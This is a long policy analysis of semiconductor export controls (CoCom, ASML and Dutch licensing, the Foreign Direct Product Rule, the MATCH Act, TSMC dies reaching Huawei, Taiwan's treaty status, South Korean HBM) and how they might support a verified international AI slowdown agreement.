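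Both governments learned of the sale only after Hitori Kumagai, who had worked for a trading company involved in the deal, wrote to CoCom in December 1985. Japan's trade ministry questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. Washington kept supplying evidence, and Japanese police raided the company after the story reached the press in early 1987.

The Japanese government barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. A court later fined the company and gave two of its employees suspended sentences. The chairman and president of its parent company resigned. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. In 1988 Congress passed a law that banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years. For the same period, it barred the US government from buying from the two parent companies, with exceptions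 for some defence needs. The law also required presidents to penalise foreign companies whose future sales broke CoCom rules and substantially helped the Soviet military.

In the condition A + pS > G, the gain G was a $17 million contract, while the possible punishment S threatened Toshiba's sales in the United States, worth billions of dollars a year. The exporters evidently thought that p was close to zero, and for several years they were right. Japan responded by raising its penalties and hiring more licensing staff. An AI agreement that left each member to inspect its own data centres would also make violations unlikely to be caught, since a government has little reason to look hard for violations by a company it is proud of.

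### Easier licences for countries outside the club

Soviet buyers could also buy from countries outside CoCom. The United States addressed this partly through section 5(k) of its Export Administration Act, which offered non-members the same treatment as members for US exports if they agreed to controls comparable in practice to CoCom's. This meant fewer licences and shorter delays. The United States negotiated on these terms with neutral European states such as Switzerland, Finland and Sweden, and with Singapore and South Korea in Asia.

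Singapore and South Korea valued quicker access to American components because they were building electronics industries that needed them. They could get it without joining a Western bloc or voting on its control lists, and Washington did not have to give them a veto. A slowdown agreement could use the same arrangement for states that are unwilling to sign the agreement but want to keep buying chips.

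CoCom closed in March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, also decides by consensus, and Russia is a member. As Allen and Goldston explain in *U.S. Allies' Export Controls* (2025), adding an item to its lists can take up to three years, and its founding document rules out measures directed against a particular state. The arrangement was therefore of little use when the United States decided to restrict China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Washington acted alone in October 2022 and then asked the Netherlands and Japan to follow.

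### What The Hague granted and what it withheld

The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine to a Chinese customer. According to Allen and Goldston, the first Trump administration reportedly persuaded it in 2019 by showing Dutch leaders classified intelligence on the dangers of China acquiring the technology. In an October 2020 memo, the Dutch defence ministry similarly concluded that further exports of advanced chip technology would make it more likely that a NATO country would have to defend itself against advanced weapons. The ministry also noted that the United States, "our most important strategic security partner", had made an emphatic appeal. Shared fear and Dutch dependence on American protection both favoured restricting exports, so it is hard to say which was decisive.

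The next request concerned deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which put a thin layer of water between the lens and the silicon to print finer patterns. They are less capable than EUV machines, but a factory can make fairly advanced chips with them by exposing the same layer of the chip several times. The Netherlands and Japan announced controls in March 2023, five months after the American rules. Japan's controls covered 23 types of equipment and took effect in July. The Dutch licence requirement covered the NXT:2000 series and more advanced machines, and took effect in September.

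Chinese factories used the eleven months to stockpile chipmaking equipment. China's imports of it rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, according to a Financial Times analysis of customs data that Allen and Goldston cite. Most of the equipment came from the Netherlands and Japan.

In October 2023 the United States restricted two older immersion machines, the 1970i and 1980i, without waiting for Dutch consent, arguing that they contained some American parts. The Star's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024) reports that the Dutch government responded in September 2024 with its own licence requirement for the same two models. The machines stayed under control, but Dutch officials now decided on each application. In January 2025 the government announced that, from April, it would also require licences for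 measuring and testing equipment and some software.

The Dutch government has not matched all of the American restrictions. It has not banned sales to China as such. In written answers printed in Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma's *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (2026), trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that Dutch policy is neutral between countries, that officials judge each application on its merits and that an export control is not an export ban. American officials, by contrast, start by presuming they will refuse. The 2023 Dutch measures also lacked American-style restrictions on what citizens may do for Chinese chip factories and on sales to named Chinese companies. Japan's controls had similar gaps. Kevin Wolf, a former US export control official whom Allen and Goldston quote, concluded that Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell China items and services that their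 American competitors could not.

Servicing is the largest remaining gap in the controls. Lithography machines need constant calibration and repair, so a government that blocks servicing can degrade equipment sold years ago. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, American toolmakers are barred from servicing advanced Chinese factories, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can still do so. Allen and Goldston earlier mentioned an allegation that The Hague declined to renew ASML's licence to service its systems in China. If it did, the refusal cannot have covered all servicing, because the two governments were still arguing about it in 2026.

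Dutch law explains only part of the reluctance. European rules let a member state restrict exports for reasons of public security, and the Netherlands used that power in 2023. Japan restricted exports under a 1949 law. Both governments could have done more. Another reason for the reluctance is money, since China provided 33 per cent of ASML's revenue in 2025, though the company expected that share to fall to about 20 per cent in 2026.

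### How an American rule reaches a foreign factory

Washington could restrict the two older machines without Dutch consent because American export law applies to many goods made abroad. It covers a foreign product if controlled American parts make up enough of its value, normally more than 25 per cent for a shipment to China. The Foreign Direct Product Rule can also cover products with no American parts, depending on how they were made.

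Suppose a company in Asia makes a chip for a Chinese customer. The company needs an American licence if the sale meets two conditions. First, the chip must be the direct product of American technology or software, or come from a factory whose main equipment is such a product. Nearly all advanced chips meet this condition, because American companies supply much of the design software and many of the machines. Second, the customer, the destination or the intended use must be one that the rule names. The requirement applies even if the chip never enters the United States and no American owns any part of the company.

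The company's own government might not recognise this claim, but the company usually obeys because it could lose American software, spare parts and customers if it broke the rule. The rule's effect therefore depends mainly on A, the value of the access the company would lose.

The foreign direct product rule dates from 1959 but had limited importance until 2020, when the first Trump administration rewrote it to stop foreign factories from making chips for Huawei with American equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration extended it to advanced AI processors bound for China. In December 2024 it issued the rule's widest version for chipmaking equipment.

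The December 2024 version covers foreign-made tools that contain any amount of American integrated circuits, so the usual 25 per cent threshold does not apply. It also treats a chip as American if the factory that made it used American machines. Allen and Goldston point out that this definition covers effectively all chips. Nearly every modern tool has a chip in its control system, so nearly every tool can fall under American law if it is on the controlled list and bound for a restricted Chinese factory.

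The rule then exempted certain countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which had adopted controls of their own. Israel, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan were not exempt, so the rule covered four of the five smaller states in question but not the two strongest foreign toolmaking countries. The package also restricted South Korean high-bandwidth memory. South Korea could hope for an exemption if it introduced equivalent controls.

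Section 5(k) had made a similar bargain in the 1980s, when a country that copied Western controls gained easier access to American goods. In 2024 a country that copied American controls could instead escape a restriction that Washington had just placed on its exports. Washington gives up less by offering only this relief, and smaller states have less reason to be grateful.

European governments defeated an earlier American attempt to control exports from Europe. In 1982 President Ronald Reagan prohibited European subsidiaries and licensees of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France told their companies to honour the contracts, and a court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, an American-owned company, to deliver its goods despite the ban. Reagan lifted the ban after five months. The Europeans had acted together, and most of the companies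 could complete their contracts. But a chip toolmaker that lost American parts and software today might be unable to build more machines.

### The bill to make allies match American controls

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, would set a timetable for this pressure. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, Senator Pete Ricketts gives one of the sponsors' main reasons, which is that American restrictions on chipmaking equipment are stronger than those of close allies.

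The first draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), required American officials to begin negotiating at once with every friendly country that makes key equipment. These countries would have 150 days to block sales of the equipment to China and to stop servicing it in listed Chinese factories. The administration could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps. After that, the United States would assert jurisdiction over the ally's exports. The draft covered all immersion DUV machines, and it applied to foreign products containing any amount of controlled American content.

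A House committee softened the text before approving it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) lengthened the deadline to 240 days, with one extension of up to 60 days. It replaced outright refusal of licences with a presumption of refusal and asked officials to identify which machines were true chokepoints. Washington could lift its controls on a country that adopted matching ones, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the country had weakened its own. Officials would also write to the heads of foreign toolmakers explaining the penalties.

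Even the longer deadline is short by past standards. The Dutch took eleven months to put their first immersion controls into effect after the American rules of 2022, and another eleven to take over control of the 1970i and 1980i. A state counts as an "allied supplier country" if it makes the equipment, whether or not it is allied with the United States. Israel, Singapore or Taiwan could therefore face the same deadline if American officials decided that a factory there made one of the key machines.

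The committee approved the bill on 22 April by 36 votes to 8, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. By November its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego thought the proposal was too broad and might have to wait until the next year. He still expected enough support in Congress for continued restrictions.

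The Dutch government has fought the bill since the spring. In Washington in June, Sjoerdsma warned against "cooperation by force" (Sterling and Alper, *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*). On the same visit he signed the declaration that brought the Netherlands into Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain group. In November he told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill extremely imprudent on 2 December and planned to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami (Xinhua, *Le PM néerlandais critique le projet américain de nouvelles restrictions*, 2026).

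If the bill passes, the Dutch government also intends to ask Washington not to enforce it, and to consider countermeasures with the European Union itself, according to a Reuters report cited in Ma's *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (2026). The Dutch objection is partly commercial, because up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Sjoerdsma has said repeatedly that he shares the American concern about uncontrolled exports, but he objects to another country making the decision.

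### Whether pressure works, and for how long

David Feith of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told a Senate committee in June 2026 that export controls work best where they target real chokepoints. Feith's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) calls EUV the clearest example, because coordination with the Netherlands since 2019 has helped keep China from making the most advanced chips at scale. Feith also cites estimates that Nvidia's leading AI chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

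These figures suggest that the controls have slowed China, but they do not show that forcing allies works better than persuading them. The Dutch agreed to hold back EUV machines after seeing intelligence and talking with American officials, years before Washington claimed authority over any ASML sale. The 1970i and 1980i are better evidence that force works, because Washington imposed a restriction on them and the Dutch turned it into national law within a year. But these are two models in the middle of ASML's range, and the MATCH Act would cover much more of its business in China and the servicing of machines it has already sold.

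CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* questions whether Washington can align allied controls as the bill assumes, and warns of strain on relations with Europe. American policy has also been inconsistent. Feith, who supports the bill, notes that the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell China its H20 chips in July 2025 and the more powerful H200 that December. The administration also shelved a rule against subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies after Beijing threatened retaliation. Dutch ministers who give up sales to support American policy therefore have reason to wonder whether Washington will bargain it away.

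China also puts pressure on the same companies. In *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma*, Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament that a Chinese decree allows countermeasures against foreign laws that apply outside their own countries, and that Beijing has announced a list of organisations and people that help to enforce such laws. ASML could face American penalties for servicing a Chinese factory and Chinese penalties for refusing. An agreement between the two great powers would remove this conflict, because Beijing would have no reason to punish a company for applying limits that China itself had accepted. But it would not replace the lost sales, and if it capped the production of AI chips everywhere, ASML might sell fewer machines to Taiwan and South Korea as well.

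A slower danger is that companies redesign their products to avoid American law. After Congress put commercial satellites under the strict rules for weapons exports in the late 1990s, the European manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space advertised satellites without controlled American parts and sold several to China. These satellites helped to change American policy even though they still contained some controlled parts. American manufacturers complained of lost business, and Congress relaxed the rules in a law signed in 2013. The company gave up the product line after American investigators found the controlled parts.

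Chipmaking tools would be harder to redesign. ASML develops and makes the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego, at a company it bought in 2013, and has spent decades fitting its suppliers' parts together. The MATCH Act's first draft also limited its main controls to equipment that no country of concern could make in volume at a comparable standard, so Chinese buyers would have no equal substitute at first. They would still have a stronger reason to buy inferior tools and help the makers improve them. Feith answers that Beijing was seeking self-reliance long before the controls, and that relaxing them would only give Chinese companies better tools to learn from. Feith is persuasive about China's intentions, but guaranteed customers can still speed up an effort that China would have made anyway.

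Foreign suppliers have a weaker motive than Chinese buyers to leave the American system, because their largest customers depend on it too. Under the December 2024 definition, leaving would require control chips from a factory that used no American machines, and replacing American components with European or Japanese ones would not be enough. China has the strongest reason to build such factories, so a toolmaker that left would probably come to depend on China instead of the United States.

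## Taiwan and the manufacture of AI chips

Most of the chips made with ASML's best machines come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan. According to Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026), Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced logic chips, the kind that AI processors need. Taiwanese companies also assemble many of the servers that hold Nvidia's processors. The parties to a slowdown agreement could therefore count and limit most AI chips at a few sites, if Taiwan's government were willing to take part and China would let it.

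### How much production will move to Arizona

CFR's *U.S.-Taiwan Trade Agreement Leaves Major Questions Open* explains that American governments of both parties have wanted to stop relying on one foreign source for chips. In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan signed a trade and investment deal with that aim. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* lists the main terms. Taiwanese companies will invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan will provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees to support further investment. In return, the United States will charge a general tariff of no more than 15 per cent on Taiwanese goods.

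The deal also ties exemptions from any future American chip tariff to factory construction. While a Taiwanese company is building an approved factory in the United States, it may import up to 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity without paying the tariff. Once the factory is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its capacity. A company that added capacity for 100,000 silicon wafers a year could import the equivalent of 250,000 wafers duty-free during construction and 150,000 afterwards. If it used the whole allowance and sold everything in the United States, American factories would supply 40 per cent of its American sales once the new factory was finished. According to the Stimson Center, the Trump administration wants domestic production to meet the same share of American demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term.

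In July 2026 TSMC added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion and 12 factories and packaging plants, according to an announcement published by NIST, the US standards institute. The four new factories will probably make chips with 2-nanometre and newer processes, as Chan (2026), in *Taiwan's chip superpower just pledged another $100 billion*, reported. (A smaller number of nanometres indicates a newer process.)

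The factories will take years to build. Only one was operating in May 2026, and the second is due to begin mass production in 2027. Lien Hsien-ming, a leading Taiwanese economist, expects less than 15 per cent of TSMC's most advanced production to be in the United States by 2029, according to IntelliNews' *Limited shift of TSMC's advanced chips to US expected* (2026). Lien made the forecast before the July announcement, but a factory announced then is unlikely to produce much by 2029.

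Lien's figure is a share of TSMC's worldwide output, while the American target is a share of American demand. North American customers provide roughly three-quarters of TSMC's revenue, so 15 per cent of its output would meet about a fifth of their needs. That is half the target, but Intel and Samsung are expanding in the United States and could supply some of the rest.

Taiwan's government also limits what TSMC may build abroad. In late 2025 officials described the limit as an "N-2" rule, under which overseas factories must stay two generations behind the newest process in Taiwan. The first Arizona factory complies, because it makes 4-nanometre chips and TSMC began 2-nanometre production in Taiwan at the end of 2025. TSMC could also make 2-nanometre chips in Arizona under the rule if its newest process in Taiwan were two generations ahead by then. While the rule holds, inspectors counting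 the world's best AI processors would have to do most of their work in Taiwan.

### How TSMC's chips reached Huawei

TSMC made processors for Huawei until September 2020, when the rewritten Foreign Direct Product Rule forced it to stop. TSMC later filled an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company, for a chip that closely resembled the Ascend 910, an AI processor TSMC had made for Huawei.

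In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart to see who made the components, examined Huawei's newer Ascend 910B processor. It concluded that TSMC had made the main die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* reports that TSMC stopped supplying one customer, Sophgo, which denied any link to Huawei.

Estimates of how many dies Huawei obtained vary. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, government officials told CSIS, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million and that Huawei had all of them. SemiAnalysis, a chip research company, puts the number at more than 2.9 million in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

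Both estimates are large compared with Huawei's own production. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 of the more advanced 910C. Because each 910C contains two dies, the processors for both years would have needed about 2 million dies in total. Even the lower estimate would have covered almost all of them, before allowing for losses in assembly.

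In October 2025 TechInsights reported finding TSMC's dies in several samples of Huawei's 910C as well, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). SMIC, Huawei's Chinese manufacturer, was struggling to start its own production, and the stock from Taiwan gave it time to improve. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that export controls can at best slow China's efforts to build an alternative to Nvidia and TSMC. The controls' failure to keep TSMC's dies from Huawei shortened that delay.

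In November 2024, the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain advanced chips to Chinese customers. In January 2025, it blacklisted Sophgo and told foundries to presume that any advanced chip was a restricted AI processor unless a trusted designer or packaging company could show otherwise. Foundries now had to establish what they were making and could not rely as easily on what customers told them.

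Reuters reported in 2025 that TSMC might have to pay more than $1 billion to settle the American investigation, according to Verdict. No penalty of that size had followed by February 2026. That month Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, agreed to pay $252 million over unlicensed exports to SMIC. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) described this as the second-highest penalty in the export control bureau's history. The only larger one was the $300 million Seagate paid in 2023 over hard drives sold to Huawei, so TSMC cannot have paid more than $252 million by then. Even a $1 billion fine would have been modest for TSMC, equal to about four days' profit at the rate it earned between April and June 2026, when it made $22 billion.

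The size of the fine may matter less than it seems. In the condition A + pS > G, TSMC's A was enormous because it depends on American customers, software and machines. One Chinese order could not have been worth risking them, so TSMC most likely did not know whom it was supplying. Huawei had a strong motive, but it had already lost its legal access to TSMC, so Washington had little left to threaten it with.

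A chokepoint therefore works only if the company that controls it knows where its product goes. TSMC's records would have shown how many dies it made for Sophgo but not who ended up with them, and the diversion was discovered only after Huawei had put the dies in finished products. An agreement that relied on Taiwan would need to provide for tracing each large batch of AI processors to the data centre where it was installed, and for checking unfamiliar designs before production. A design check might have caught Sophgo's order, since TSMC had made a very similar chip for Huawei.

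### Taiwan's own export controls

Until 2025 Taiwan mostly left restricting Huawei to American law. In June of that year its trade administration added 601 entities from China and several other countries to its list of controlled buyers, including Huawei, SMIC and their subsidiaries. Taiwanese companies now need a permit to export to them. A researcher at a government-funded institute in Taipei told CNN that Taiwan was the second country, after the United States, to publicly list Huawei and SMIC.

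Experts consulted by CNN called the listing largely symbolic, because American rules already blocked the most important sales. Taiwanese suppliers expected little effect, according to TrendForce's *Taiwan Adds Huawei and SMIC to Export Control List* (2025). A list of names also would not have stopped Sophgo, which was not on the American list when it placed its order. The listing did have some legal value, because Taiwanese officials could now enforce a Taiwanese rule against Huawei and SMIC even if Washington relaxed its own.

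The larger gap concerned buyers not on the list. As late as June 2026, it was not a crime in Taiwan to export AI chips to China without authorisation, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026). When the authorities made their first known arrests of suspected chip smugglers that May, they had to charge the suspects with falsifying documents instead. The authorities believed the suspects had already sent at least one batch of servers to Hong Kong through Japan.

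In October the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said that Taiwan would add AI servers and the newest chips to its export control list. Smugglers would face up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500, or both, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. But on 7 December *Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government was still considering wider controls while it worked with the United States to investigate smuggling through third countries.

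Kung attributed the change to commitments in AIT and TECRO's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, which the two sides signed in February 2026 as a follow-up to the January deal. Article 5.2 requires Taiwan to align its export controls with American ones, particularly the Foreign Direct Product Rule. Taiwan must also set up criminal enforcement and extend its controls to "intangible technologies", which would include knowledge and software. In November, Chuang (2026) reported in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* that the economy ministry was planning the alignment.

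In *The Security Architecture of the Taiwan-US Trade Deal*, the law professor Ching-Fu Lin (2026) counts this alignment among the agreement's most significant elements, along with clauses that let Washington end the deal if Taiwan signs a new bilateral trade agreement with China. American control over Taiwan's chips had depended mainly on TSMC choosing to obey American law. The agreement makes both governments responsible for enforcement, although Taiwan's legislature had not yet approved it when Lin wrote in March.

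Taiwan's choice to align is not entirely free. Washington may consider Taiwan's cooperation when it grants tariff exceptions and administers export controls, so the agreement combines a reward with a threat. The reward is also uncertain. In July the United States imposed a 10 per cent tariff on certain Taiwanese products, and Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun said that the final rate would depend on an investigation into alleged excess capacity in Taiwanese manufacturing (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final*, 2026).

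Some Taiwanese specialists want Taiwan to keep more discretion over its export controls. One researcher quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) wants the government to close the gaps in its export control list without automatically copying every American designation. Taiwan's government has also been reluctant to use chips as leverage in its own disputes. In 2025 it restricted chip exports to South Africa over the location of its representative office there, but reversed the decision two days later.

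### Why Taiwan could hardly sign a treaty with China

China regards Taiwan as part of its territory, although the government in Beijing has never ruled it. The UN gave China's seat to Beijing in 1971, and few countries now have formal relations with Taipei. China would refuse to join an AI treaty that listed Taiwan as a member state, because the listing would imply that Taiwan was a state.

Beijing might propose instead that its own signature cover Taiwan. Taipei would reject this, because accepting it would concede China's claim to the island and give Beijing an argument for sending its own officials to inspect the chip factories. Leaving Taiwan out would avoid the dispute, but the treaty would then place no duties on the government that has jurisdiction over most of the world's AI chip production.

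China also objects when Taiwan makes commitments that Beijing has not approved. After reports of the planned export controls in June 2026, a Chinese spokesperson accused Taiwan's governing party of pushing for economic decoupling because of a "secessionist agenda", according to *Taiwan's DPP slammed for plan to tighten AI chip exports to mainland*, a Chinese state media article reprinted by Taiwan Sun. An agreement with Beijing might end its objection to chip limits, but Beijing would still object to Taipei signing international documents.

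### Ways round the problem

The United States and Taiwan already make detailed agreements without formally treating each other as states. Two nominally unofficial offices, the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO), sign them. The February agreement refers to "the authorities of the territory represented by" each office and avoids the word "government". The law journal note *United States and Taiwan Sign Trade Agreement* records that the two offices used the same method for a trade agreement in 2023.

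A slowdown agreement could use this route. The United States would promise China that it would secure certain limits on Taiwanese production, then obtain them from Taiwan through the two offices. China would not have to sign anything with Taipei, but it would have to accept that Washington could make commitments about Taiwan's factories, which Beijing might find almost as objectionable as Taiwan making them itself. Taipei would be taking on obligations it had no part in negotiating with China.

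The February agreement could keep Taiwan out of a Chinese-American research or verification body. One clause of Article 5.2 bars Taiwan from entering science and technology arrangements with the authorities of "countries of concern", and names AI as an especially sensitive field. If that phrase includes China, as the rest of the agreement suggests, Taiwan would need American permission to join. Washington could give permission or amend the clause, but it would need to do so openly, and some members of Congress would object.

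The World Trade Organization (WTO) is a more useful model in one respect, because China and Taiwan are both members. Its rules allow any customs territory that runs its own external trade to join, whether or not it is a state. Taiwan joined in January 2002, three weeks after China, as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu". The February agreement uses the same name.

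An AI treaty could open its rules on chip exports to customs territories in this way. The formula would fit less well if the treaty also limited training runs, since operating a data centre is not external trade. China would also have to agree to the wording. In 2001 it had a strong reason to be flexible because it was seeking WTO membership itself.

Fisheries law offers a closer precedent, because the convention that manages tuna in the western and central Pacific allows a "fishing entity" to agree in writing to be bound by its rules. Taiwan has done so and takes part in the commission as Chinese Taipei. China is also a member. The negotiators recognised that an agreement on tuna would achieve little without Taiwan's fishing fleet, one of the largest, much as an agreement on AI chips would achieve little without TSMC. An AI treaty could likewise let a "chip-producing entity" accept its limits.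 It would be harder to negotiate, because chips matter far more than tuna to China's military and economy.

The inspections of Taiwan's nuclear laboratories before 1988 are a precedent for inspecting its chip factories without recognising it as a state. The factories depend on American software and tools, so Washington could make inspections a condition of supply.

However, inspectors at TSMC would see valuable secrets. In April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced an engineer at the chip-equipment maker Tokyo Electron to ten years in prison for stealing TSMC's data. Taiwan would be very unlikely to admit Chinese inspectors, and might worry about what an international body would pass to Beijing. Inspectors could instead count and register finished processors without seeing how the factory makes them, and give both great powers only the totals. China would then have to trust people it had not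 chosen, but it would learn more about American purchases than it can today.

Taiwan has not signed the Pax Silica declaration, which shows that caution remains even in a group where China has no vote. On 27 January 2026 it issued a joint statement with the United States endorsing the declaration's principles and promising economic cooperation, and American officials have hinted that it may sign later, according to the Stimson Center. A joint statement like this lets Taiwan cooperate with the group without joining it, but does not oblige TSMC to refuse an order. It could therefore support an AI agreement politically but could not replace the binding rules.

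### What Taiwan would lose or gain from a slowdown

Semiconductors make up about a fifth of Taiwan's economy, according to another Stimson Center commentary. TSMC's net profit between April and June 2026 was 77 per cent higher than a year earlier. The company plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on new equipment and buildings this year, and its chief executive, C.C. Wei, expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030. If an agreement capped the world's total computing power for AI, some of these factories would be partly idle. A limit on only the largest training runs would do less damage, because companies would still buy processors to run existing models.

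Many Taiwanese also believe that the chip industry, which they call the "silicon shield", helps protect them from China. The United States has more reason to defend an island that makes its best processors, and China has more reason to avoid a war that could destroy factories its own economy relies on. Sacks, an Asia specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a fear that Washington will "hollow out" Taiwan's industry and then abandon the island. A slowdown that reduced demand while the Arizona factories were opening would make that fear worse.

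Michael Lin (2026), writing in the Taipei Times, takes the opposite view of the investment in America. He argues that tying Taiwan's chip industry to the American supply chain makes Taiwan's survival and American leadership in AI a "shared destiny", which gives Taipei more leverage when it asks for support against China. His argument explains why Taiwan might accept American rules, but it gives Taiwan less reason to welcome a slowdown, since American leadership in AI is part of what makes Taiwan valuable.

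The silicon shield may be weaker than either side of this debate assumes. Export controls have already cut China off from the best Taiwanese processors, so Beijing has less to lose if the factories stop. If Chinese leaders believed the United States was close to building ASI with Taiwanese chips, they would also have a new reason to blockade or attack the island. A verified limit on AI development would weaken that motive. A slowdown could therefore make Taiwan safer even if TSMC earned less, although no one can measure how much either effect matters to decisions in Beijing.

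Taiwan could also try to become the monitored supplier that the agreement relied on. If most AI processors came from a few Taiwanese factories, registering each processor at the factory would be much easier than searching for secret data centres later. Both great powers would then have reason to keep the factories working, because a war would destroy their best way to check on each other. China might want to buy a fixed quantity of registered processors for civilian use in return for its own restraint. These sales would restore some of Taiwan's business with China, but Washington would have to relax the controls it has just persuaded Taiwan to copy.

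This arrangement would suit Taiwan better than outright defiance. Taiwan has no frontier laboratory to protect, so its gain from breaking the rules, G, would come mainly from forbidden chip sales. Its A would be very large, because its factories need Dutch machines and American software as well as gallium and germanium, which come almost entirely from Chinese companies. Chinese exports of germanium to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024, according to the Stimson Center. Together, the United States and China could put more pressure on Taiwan than either can alone.

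The greater risk is another case like Sophgo, in which a customer deceives a company that would rather comply. Registration in Taiwan would also not cover the processors that SMIC makes for Huawei, so American officials would demand equal access to Chinese factories. Beijing could more easily refuse that demand if the inspectors in Taiwan worked only for Washington.

Taiwan would be useful as a monitor only while its share of production stayed high. According to the second Stimson Center commentary, the United States will need decades to develop similar advantages. Even so, Taiwan's bargaining position is strongest before the later Arizona factories open, and it would weaken faster if SMIC learned to mass-produce competitive processors.

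## South Korea and high-bandwidth memory

The processors that TSMC makes in Taiwan are of little use without fast memory, and most of that memory comes from South Korea. The parties to a slowdown agreement could therefore count AI hardware in South Korea as well as in Taiwan. South Korea also wants to build its own frontier models, so an agreement might limit its laboratories as well as its factories. It has some experience with such limits, having accepted an American cap on its missiles for 42 years.

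### Why processors wait for memory

A processor can calculate only as fast as its memory delivers numbers. A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens, and the processor has to read the model's weights again for each new token. Suppose the weights fill 100 gigabytes (GB). An ordinary server memory module delivers about 50 GB a second, so one reading would take two seconds. Eight stacks of HBM3E, the most widely sold generation of high-bandwidth memory, deliver about 1,200 GB a second each, so one reading would take about a hundredth of a second. Servers use several ordinary modules at once, which reduces the difference, but they are still slower than high-bandwidth memory.

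HBM is hard to make because one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each of 12 layers has a 98 per cent chance of surviving the process, about 78 per cent of stacks will work. If the chance is 90 per cent, only 28 per cent will.

Three companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) well. Counterpoint Research's rounded figures for April to June 2026 give SK Hynix 50 per cent of HBM revenue, Samsung 33 per cent and Micron 18 per cent, with Samsung up from 21 per cent a quarter earlier (Jie, 2026, *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*). Samsung may since have taken the lead, because Bernstein analysts estimate its HBM revenue for July to September at $8.7 billion and SK Hynix's at $7.6 billion (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*).

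Bernstein based its estimate on export statistics for the provinces where the two companies produce and package their memory. The statistics also showed that 22 per cent of September's HBM exports went to Malaysia. Inspectors could therefore learn much about the trade from public records, but they would have to follow the memory through other countries.

Chinese companies can make HBM, but not yet in large quantities. China's main producer, CXMT, had begun making small amounts of HBM3E by August 2026, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. In October it was planning to start regular production even though only 20 to 30 per cent of its output worked (Hess 2026, *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*). In November no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, and Huawei was shipping its own HBM without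 naming the source, according to Downing (2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*). HBM3E is only one generation behind the newest type, HBM4, so China's main problem is now producing enough of it.

### The American limits on memory sales

Chinese AI processors long relied on imported HBM. TechInsights found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in Huawei's processors. In December 2024 the US Commerce Department restricted HBM sales to China, using the Foreign Direct Product Rule to cover memory made in South Korea.

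The rule covers stacks that can deliver more than 2 GB of data per second for each square millimetre they occupy, a level that all HBM then in production exceeded, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). An HBM3E stack delivers roughly 1,200 GB per second from about 110 square millimetres, or about 11 GB per second per square millimetre. Officials apply a presumption of denial to licence applications if the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in China, and a presumption of approval for foreign companies' operations there.

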